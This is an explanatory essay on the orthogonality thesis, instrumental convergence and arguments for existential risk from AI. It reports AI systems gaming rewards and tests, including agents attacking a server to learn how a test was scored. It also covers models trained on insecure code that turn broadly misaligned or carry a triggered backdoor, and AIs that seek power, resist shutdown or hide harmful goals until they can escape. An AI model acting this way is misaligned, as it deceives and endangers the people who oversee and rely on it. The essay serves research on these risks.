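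IQ tests, planning benchmarks and ARC-AGI-3 don't measure reflection on goals, so their results can't show whether it correlates with planning skill. To find out, researchers would need to score how readily a system questions a goal it already has, then compare systems that plan well with systems that plan badly. They would also need to distinguish real reconsideration from text that developers have trained a model to write.

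## Can the same ability be trained in the service of any goal?

Training shapes both what an AI system can do and what it tends to pursue, so developers don't choose its intelligence and its goals separately. Even if ability and final goals are different things, some goals might make ability easier to acquire, or acquiring ability might push a system towards particular goals.

A single trained system with great skill and a pointless goal would show that the two can occur together. How likely this is depends on what training usually produces.

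### Rewarding anything at all

According to Dung, critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current AI research suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Developers write the reward function, the rule that sets these numbers, and they can use the same learning method whatever the rule rewards. Dung concludes that they can train a system to excel at optimising more or less any reward function. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to pursue only the score in a video game.

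A badly written reward function can train a system to be very good at something nobody wanted. Game-playing systems often find an exploit that earns points without playing the game as intended, and may then move in circles indefinitely to collect them.

These cases show that a system can skilfully pursue a pointless goal, at least in Dung's undemanding sense, where ascribing a goal to a system just describes a pattern in its behaviour. They reveal less about what goals the system has in any fuller sense. Developers use a reward function during training, but the finished system need not represent it anywhere. Similarly, a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may now sit to get a biscuit, to please its owner or out of habit, and its behaviour looks the same in each case.

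Dung concedes that the reward must not be too sparse. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward only at the exit, after 20 correct choices between left and right. If it chooses at random, it will reach the exit about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no success to learn from. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce a superintelligence's ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only a few could, this ability would indirectly restrict a system's goals.

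His argument may not extend to other kinds of training either. In supervised learning, a system learns to reproduce correct answers, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has claimed that systems trained only in this way can't have goals. Commercial language models are a mixed case, because developers first train them to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning.

### Goals that help a limited learner

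A developer could help the robot in the maze by also rewarding it for reaching places it hasn't visited. But the robot would then be learning to pursue something other than what the developer ultimately wants.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied this difference with simulated animals. An animal's fitness measures how well it does by evolution's standard, while its rewards drive its learning. Each animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one each time it eats. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but the animal can't eat while thirsty, and a drink keeps thirst away for only about ten steps on average. The corners vary from life to life, so each animal has to learn where the food and water are.

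Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave different rewards for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They then measured fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best function:

| State of the animal | Gain in fitness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

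Animals with these rewards ate more than animals whose rewards depended only on eating. Every reward function that did better than the best eating-only function gave a hungry animal less reward when it was also thirsty. The best penalty for thirst was 0.04, the difference between the first two rewards in the table. Some functions rewarded being free of thirst so much that the animals didn't eat often enough.

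In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only from halfway through the animals' lives. The best reward function made a hungry animal prefer a half-open box to a closed one. Animals with this preference spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks like play, so they knew what to do when the food arrived.

An animal that understood its situation perfectly would drink to be able to eat, and wouldn't need to find thirst unpleasant in itself. The extra reward for drinking seems to make up for limited understanding. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea by varying how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors, and its designer wants it to eat as many as possible. Some birds were rewarded only for eating worms, while others could also get a reward for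 doing things they hadn't done recently.

The extra reward made no difference to birds that couldn't plan at all, which moved at random, or to birds that could plan at least eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. It helped birds between these extremes a lot, sometimes as much as being able to plan two steps further.

Sorg and colleagues then let the bird plan far ahead but hid each worm until the bird was on the same square.

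| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Wants only worms | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Wants worms, but cares more about doing something new | 75 |
| Wants only worms, and keeps track of where it has looked | 115 |

The first bird's reward matched its designer's goal exactly, yet it did far worse than a bird that moved at random, presumably because it kept acting on a mistaken model of its surroundings. The best reward for a bird with the same limits weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating.

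The last row supports the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. A bird that wants only worms can do best of all if it has a good enough memory. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from having a goal different from its designer's. But any real system is limited compared with the world it acts in, so the other rows matter more for predicting what developers will build. They suggest that some goals make a limited system much more capable than others do.

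The goals that helped in these experiments were avoiding thirst, opening boxes and doing something new, none of which is a moral goal. Developers might find that rewarding an AI agent for exploring or acquiring resources also makes it more capable. Bostrom expected a paperclip maximiser to seek resources only as a means of making paperclips, but an agent rewarded for acquiring them might seek them for their own sake, and keep acquiring them even when it has no further use for them.

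### Does general learning teach ethics?

The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful about what a capable learner picks up. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) explores a possible "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If the two capacities develop together, removing one might seriously impair the other, whereas engineers could remove a separate ethics component added to a finished intelligence without damaging the rest.

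Railton draws on research about how infants learn. Children become fluent in a language with little explicit teaching, and he thinks they can do this by finding patterns in the speech around them, as AI language systems do. They seem to learn about people in a similar way. By nine months they can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and by 12 to 16 months they can relate means to goals. Later they understand that someone else may have a false belief or hide an emotion. Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so to predict what will happen next, an infant needs to represent their points of view as well as its own. By three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes inappropriate harm.

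He also cites studies indicating that psychopaths have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes, even for themselves. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans, although popular culture often portrays them as brilliant and controlled.

It is suggestive that the lack of concern and the lack of control occur together in humans, but this doesn't show that either causes the other. A single abnormality of brain development could cause both, and machines might have neither or only one.

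People with "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case for Railton, who accepts that they may be quite intelligent and may succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. But he distinguishes exploiting a community that produces knowledge from building one. Experimenters study this difference with trust games, in which one player hands over money that then grows, and the other decides how much to give back. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects this hands over nothing. People with Machiavellian personalities are more likely to play selfishly, but Railton says that no known human community mostly plays this way, and that the communities that work together most effectively do so the least. He makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept its own to gain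 an advantage.

However, a new AI system wouldn't have to build a community that produces knowledge. It could use the libraries, laboratories and websites that humans have already built, as a Machiavellian person does. The cars could also share data for reasons unrelated to ethics. For example, copies of a paperclip maximiser would share everything they learned about making paperclips.

Railton thinks an AI could respond to ethical considerations without human feelings if it modelled other agents' internal states well and gave their goals intrinsic weight in its own decisions. Training a system to predict people rewards good modelling, but a system can predict people's goals perfectly without giving those goals any weight, as Dung argued with the example of amoralists.

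Railton's suggestion is about what learning tends to produce. As Dung points out, he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If Railton is right, a dangerous superintelligence could be less likely, but it would still be possible.

### Values as filters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that real-world intelligence can't work without a rich set of values. Its argument starts from the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns, a game of chess can go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess has far more possibilities, so an agent that evaluated each one by its effect on a single final goal would never finish. Evolution solved this problem for animals by giving them many partly independent values that filter the possibilities. An animal that spits out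 a bitter berry avoids poison without considering how poison would affect its chances of reproducing.

Language models have a different filter. They produce plausible continuations of a text, and they learned what is plausible from texts by people who mostly had ordinary values. The paper gives the example of asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. The paper claims that even if the model knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, the probability that it would suggest using human bodies is zero, because the idea is so alien to what it has learned.

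An agent plausibly needs filters, but they need not contain human values. AlphaZero handles the same enormous number of possible chess games by using a neural network to pick out promising moves, and that filter contains no values except winning. A paperclip maximiser could in principle learn which kinds of action tend to lead to paperclips and ignore the rest. It would sometimes overlook a good option, as every real agent does.

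The argument is therefore best read as a claim about the systems that companies currently build. Training on human texts gives a model some reason to behave as decent people would expect, and a system that learned in another way might have no such reason. But a probability of zero is far too confident. The paper itself gives the example of a model that is asked to help someone who is about to lose their job and might look for incriminating information to blackmail their boss. It recommends training models not to do such things, which would be unnecessary if plausibility alone ruled them out. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored had also learned from human texts.

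### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Learning can also affect a goal by changing what the agent thinks exists. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, so it is no longer obvious what its goal requires. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an account of what exists), and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

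His worked example is simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but the squares in between look the same. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's method is to find a translation between the two pictures of the corridor. With a good translation, the agent can use either picture to work out the other's predictions about what moving left or right will do and what the agent will see. The agent can then give each new square the value of the old square or squares that correspond to it. A computer search found the translation in the second column below. The third column shows the result for the agent's goal, and the fourth shows the result for a different goal.

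| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives unchanged. An agent that wanted the second square would also still go there, but it would now find the middle square half as good, although its old goal did not cover a middle square. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He says that defining the goal entirely by the agent's inputs, as AIXI's designer did, would avoid these crises, but he finds this unsatisfying because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for that.

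Jessica Taylor uses this problem in *The Obliqueness Thesis* to argue against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two versions in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The basic version, like Bostrom's, is only about which agents are possible. The strong version adds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal.

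Taylor takes the strong version to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence plus a specification of its goal. For example, if the intelligence takes 10,000 bits and the goal takes 100, the agent should take about 10,100. But suppose the goal fits badly with how the agent represents the world, and connecting the two takes another 20 bits. If every extra bit makes a program half as likely, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments, this agent is about a million times less likely than one whose goal fits. Such an agent is still possible, so the basic version of the thesis could be true even if the strong one is false.

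Taylor expects such mismatches because more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies. She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant around the human level of intelligence and become a less natural thing to care about above it. She finds the known ways of translating old goals, including de Blanc's, unsatisfactory.

Her argument works best for goals whose objects turn out not to exist. A chemist whose final goal was to collect phlogiston, the substance people once thought was released by burning, would have found after learning about oxygen that there was nothing to collect. The argument works less well for paperclips. Physicists who know that atoms are not fundamental can still find their keys, and a superintelligence should be at least as good at recognising a paperclip. It might classify borderline cases strangely, but it would still be dangerous to people if it wanted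 to use their bodies as raw material.

Taylor also argues that intelligence affects the structure of an agent's preferences. Suppose someone would pay £1 to swap tea for coffee, £1 to swap coffee for cocoa and £1 to swap cocoa for tea. A trader could take £3 from them each round and leave them with the drink they started with. Very intelligent agents will tend to avoid losing money like this, so their preferences should become more consistent. But an agent that wants only paperclips can still have perfectly consistent preferences.

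For this reason, Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all agents' final goals tend to converge as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones. Her model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market between programs. The algorithm could settle on any probability for a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved, but along the way it keeps revising that probability to fit with its others. Taylor thinks values may similarly change with reflection without having a fixed endpoint.

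Taylor guesses that values are very closely tied to intelligence, though she admits it's unclear what question her guess would answer. The researcher Wei Dai replied that aligning AI with human values is as important as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Taylor doesn't claim that they would share values or be moral.

### Training a model to write insecure code

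Most of these arguments predate today's language models or don't test them. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Emergent Misalignment* by training them to do one bad thing and then checking how they behaved elsewhere. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them.

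The trained model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users asking for the flawed code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Both models had practised writing the same code, so the coding skill can't explain why they behaved differently. The difference seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's purposes.

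In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. This is good evidence that much the same abilities can go with different conduct, because the same learned parameters produced both behaviors. It also shows that what a model knows about ethics is distinct from what it tends to do, because the model still gave acceptable answers without the trigger and so hadn't lost the knowledge it needed to give them.

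Later studies made it less likely that the bad behaviour was just a sign of a damaged model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, yet 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. However, a model that still writes coherent answers may have become worse at planning.

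The effect can also be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced much of it to patterns inside the model that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". Training a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

These results partly support the orthogonality thesis, because a little extra training can make a capable model's conduct much worse or much better, so its ability doesn't determine its conduct. But they also complicate the thesis, because the model's tendencies aren't independent of one another. Developers who train a model to deceive users about code may also change how it talks about human freedom. This makes some combinations of goals more likely than others, which could help people if training a model to be honest in a few areas made it more honest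 in general.

Most of the tests examined models' written answers to questions, which isn't the same as pursuing a goal over a long period. A model that writes that AI should enslave humans may be imitating a villain from its training data. That would be less worrying in a chatbot than in an agent that can run commands, because the agent might do what the villain would do.

### Do preferences become more alike as models grow?

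Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for final values more directly. They described 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then checked how well a single scale of value, or utility function, could account for each model's choices.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. One test was whether a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the example of the three drinks. Choosing at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. This fits Taylor's prediction that preferences become more consistent as intelligence increases.

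The preferences of more capable models were also more similar to one another. This could be evidence against the orthogonality thesis, but Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may be the cause. A larger model may reproduce the attitudes in the shared texts more accurately, just as two students who learn history from the same textbook will agree more as they study harder, even where the textbook is wrong.

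The preferences the models converged on were not reliably good either. Some models valued the lives of people from certain countries above the lives of others, though they might well have rejected that ranking if asked whether all lives matter equally. A model can give the accepted answer to an ethical question and still make choices that conflict with it.

It is also uncertain how much these choices between written descriptions reveal about what a model would do as an agent. If they do reveal something, the similarity between models helps predict what the next language model trained on similar texts will prefer. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence itself requires those preferences, because Mazeika and colleagues changed them by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political biases became smaller, including in situations outside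 the training.

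## What is left of the argument for existential risk if the two notions differ?

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that AI is safe. They think so much is at stake that existential risk deserves investigation even if the standard argument fails. A rebuilt argument would have to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout and show that a dangerous system is likely enough to worry about, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

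### Bad designs and bad users

If Müller and Cannon are right, the main danger comes from highly capable instrumental AI that people design or use badly. They say this makes the "control problem" of keeping powerful AI under human control very different. Presumably people would worry less about a superintelligence escaping and more about who can give orders to a powerful planner and how carefully they word them.

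Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes Russell's story about a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone alive several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test drugs. Thorstad also mentions a real agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

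People could misuse a machine that is good at planning even if it has no strange goal of its own. If a terrorist asks it how to poison a city's water, the harmful goal is the terrorist's. This risk doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or on a singularity. An AI that questioned its goals might be safer here, because it might refuse to help.

Bad design is hard to separate from loss of control, though. Russell's system could give everyone tumours only if nobody stopped it, and a planner that foresaw people trying to stop it would have a reason to block them.

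### An argument that doesn't mention intelligence

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) around planners of this kind, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It defines agentic planning as using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

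A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power. Such a planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require general intelligence. It would apply to a system that was brilliant at persuasion and engineering but couldn't write an ironic limerick. Dung likewise thinks superiority in a few strategic domains might be enough to overpower humanity.

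Thorstad restates the argument as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, whose objectives suit humans, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
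5. This will continue until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's version, each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, so readers can give each a probability and multiply them. A reader who gives each claim a probability of 80% gets an overall risk of about 26%, while one who gives each 50% gets less than 2%.

These claims don't use the word "intelligence" or imply that an AI's goal could be anything, so the charge of equivocation doesn't apply to them. Müller and Cannon's question about reflection still applies, though. A system that can predict what would happen if it had more computing power can presumably also predict what would happen if it had a different goal, so strategic awareness seems to bring at least the ability to think about one's goals.

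Carlsmith can accept this, because his argument only requires that some systems keep objectives that conflict with human interests. Someone who expects reflection to improve an AI's goals should assign lower probabilities to the claims about alignment and power-seeking, but that expectation doesn't reveal a flaw in the argument's logic.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe intelligence simply as predicting the world and steering it towards some outcomes rather than others. This is instrumental intelligence, and it can extend to any range of tasks. Häggström argues that both premises of the standard argument need only instrumental intelligence.

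The orthogonality thesis is plausible on this definition. Two excellent navigators with the same charts will agree about the tides and the rocks but may be sailing to different ports, and improving their predictions wouldn't make them agree about where to go.

The singularity claim becomes harder to defend, because a system like AlphaZero plans superbly in games without threatening anyone. Its defenders need evidence that developers will build planners that can also predict and steer people, computers and institutions. There is more such evidence now than in 2021, because language models that can write commands have already acted outside the games and tests they were given.

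A system that predicts everything relevant to its plans should also be able to predict what it would want after thinking about its goals for a year. It could then judge its plans either by its present goal or by the goal it expected to have later, like Marian with her blue wall.

Systems of both kinds could be equally good at prediction and steering. The thin definition therefore makes the argument valid, but we can't infer from it which kind developers are likely to build.

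### General ability without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that general ability could come as a comprehensive set of AI services instead of an agent. One service might translate documents, another might design computer chips, and another might develop new services for tasks that nobody has automated yet. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligence, but each would work on a limited task for a user.

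For example, a hospital that wants a new drug could use one service to suggest molecules, another to predict side effects and another to plan a trial. Doctors would decide after each step whether to continue. None of the services would need the final goal of curing the disease, or have a reason to preserve itself after finishing its task.

The whole set of services would have the breadth of general intelligence, the individual services would do the planning, and the users would do the reflecting. If the services were as loosely integrated as the corporations Bostrom excluded, he wouldn't call the set a superintelligence. The standard argument would have no single system to apply to, although a user could still ask a service to do something terrible.

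However, people may prefer agents. The doctors slow the work down by checking each step, so a rival that lets software pass results directly between services could get its drug sooner. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how developers already turn language models into agents. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and updates it as results come in. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human workers. Drexler's proposal therefore supports the claim that general ability doesn't require an agent more strongly than the claim that developers will do without one.

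### From possible to probable

The orthogonality thesis covers only which goals are possible, but the risk depends on how probable the bad ones are. Dung accepts that if learning made a superintelligence very likely to be moral, as Railton hopes, this would undermine arguments for existential risk even though the thesis could still be true. He concludes that the risk is significant if superintelligence will probably come to exist and if giving it harmless goals turns out to be very difficult, and he calls both strong assumptions.

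The risk also depends on how bad an AI's goals are. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of taking power from humanity, or want something else enough to outweigh that harm.

Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he thinks systems with broad training are much less likely to make such mistakes. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save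 lives and end suffering.

This answer is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do in the middle of a long task. Language models have cheated on tasks even when they could explain why cheating is wrong.

Müller accepted that the argument might need loss of control to be only possible, not certain. Even a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence would be alarming. But a weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, and the risk depends on how likely loss of control and harmful goals are to occur together.

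Suppose a future AI has a 40% chance of escaping human control and a 30% chance of having goals that would be disastrous if it escaped. These two figures alone don't determine the risk.

| How escape and harmful goals are related | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| An AI that can escape never has harmful goals | 0% |
| They are unrelated | 12% |
| An AI with harmful goals always escapes | 30% |

Müller and Cannon's suspicion about AI that can look beyond its task supports something close to the first row. But an AI with harmful goals might have the most to gain from escaping, and a reason to hide those goals until it could escape. That would bring the risk closer to 30%. The charge of equivocation is now a question of how strongly two features of an AI are correlated, and in which direction.

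### Do most goals give an AI a reason to seek power?

If nearly every goal gave an AI a strong reason to take power from humans, we wouldn't need to know which goal it had. This is why instrumental convergence matters so much to the argument.

Thorstad distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third would establish that a catastrophe will happen. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

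Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For instance, whether an action promotes a goal can depend on what it is compared with. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but spending twenty years trying to become one might be worse than their other options.

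In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to investigate what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. Each way the world could turn out has a random value for Sia, independent of the others, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

If Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow found three biases, which small examples can illustrate:

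- **Leaving less to chance.** Two options have certain outcomes, and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain option about 35%. The average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single one.
- **Having more choices later.** Sia sees five prizes, one per day, and can take each day's prize or wait. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits on the first day with a probability of 80%.
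- **Keeping its desires.** Sia can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Of the three possible outcomes, two involve keeping its desires, so it keeps them two times in three.

The last result assumes that Sia judges the future by its present desires, which *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires.

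Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement in Sia, an agent with random desires. Even the bias towards having more choices can put Sia in danger. For example, Sia might have to choose between staying safe, which ends the game, and playing Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives. Random desires make Sia more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

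He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

The weakest part of Gallow's model is its assumption that the values an agent assigns to different worlds are independent. An agent that wants paperclips will like any world with lots of them, whether it got them by becoming rich or in some other way. Most of Sia's possible desires are therefore unlike the goals people worry about, so it isn't surprising that money doesn't help with them. In an online discussion, Gallow agreed that the place to object is his probability distribution over desires. But he asked critics which distribution they would use instead, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't specify one.

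### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. The agents he considers care only about final outcomes, and they can reach the same outcome by different routes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

Suppose an agent values three possible outcomes, red, green and blue, at random. In a weak position it can choose red or green, while in a strong position it can choose any of the three. If blue is its favourite, which happens one time in three, it prefers the strong position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it tosses a coin. Overall, it chooses the strong position two times in three.

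Power can also be so useful that an agent would choose it whatever its goal. Suppose the agent can't rule out any colour in the weak position, but can guarantee any colour in the strong one. It will then choose the strong position unless it is indifferent between the colours. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might come close to being this useful, because they help with almost anything.

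Tarsney's results also give some support to the idea that agents will try to survive. A living agent could do nothing, with the same outcome as if it had died, but it also has other options. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation.

Real choices usually involve trading one kind of power for another, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are four outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the others with a 1/3 chance each, or raise one to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others with 1/6 each. The table shows the expected value of each power for two kinds of agent.

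| Agent | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which power it will choose.

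Complete power would give both agents everything they want, but they would not take the same risks to get it. Suppose each already has its preferred power from the table, and a failed attempt to take over would leave it with 0. The hard-to-please agent should try if its chance of success is above 50%, but the easily pleased agent should never try, because it is already certain of an outcome it values fully.

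Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If AI systems have many strong rivals, and seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources, the idea may be of little help in predicting what they will do. His results are therefore most worrying if something like the singularity claim is true, so they can't replace that claim in the argument.

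One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping someone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way, as with a paperclip maximiser and the people whose atoms it could use.

### Counting goals and training them

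Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting possible goals. He examines a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). It implies that an agent would do better to avoid shutdown under most ways of shuffling its rewards among the states it could reach, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. If a patient agent can choose between shutdown and five other states, and can stay in whichever it chooses, shutdown will have the highest reward in only one shuffle out of six.

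He then imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, it will contain the highest reward in 100 out of 105 cases, or about 95%. By the same reasoning, almost every agent would choose to go there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

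Thorstad prefers to say that real agents don't get their values at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her doesn't have those values merely by luck, even if she could have committed many different crimes. Likewise, if a superintelligence can learn morality reasonably well and is trained reasonably well, most of the goals it could have in principle might be very unlikely.

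This is a strong objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw, but it doesn't show that training will select good ones. In the experiments with simulated animals and birds, the most useful rewards included rewards for things the designer didn't ultimately want. Training could similarly make an AI more interested in resources than a random agent would be. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

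Gallow thinks the next step is careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Neither a theorem about all possible goals nor a polite answer from a chatbot can replace that work.

### Putting the objections into the estimate

Häggström showed in his treatment of the Tall Order that an objection that might be wrong lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it. The earlier example assumed that a moral superintelligence would be safe, but it might not be.

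Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that any superintelligence would be bound by morality, as the Tall Order implies. You put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 2% if this is true, perhaps because morality might not favour human survival, or because a less intelligent planner might destroy humanity first. If it is false, you put the risk at 20%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give an overall risk of

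0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 20% = 0.6% + 14% = 14.6%.

The objection has reduced the 20% estimate by about a quarter. Even if you were 90% confident that a superintelligence would be moral, the risk would still be 3.8%. Müller and Cannon expect that a superintelligence would be *able* to question its goals, but this justifies a smaller reduction than the Tall Order does, because an AI could question a bad goal and keep it.

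Häggström estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. He stresses that he isn't asking people to worry about a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Müller and Cannon think discussing the risk would be justified even if the probability were very small.

The calculation also assumes that believing the objection doesn't change what people do. If developers took fewer precautions because they expected a superintelligence to be moral, the risk in the case where they were wrong might rise from 20% to 30%. The overall risk would then be 0.6% + 21% = 21.6%, higher than if nobody had thought of the objection.
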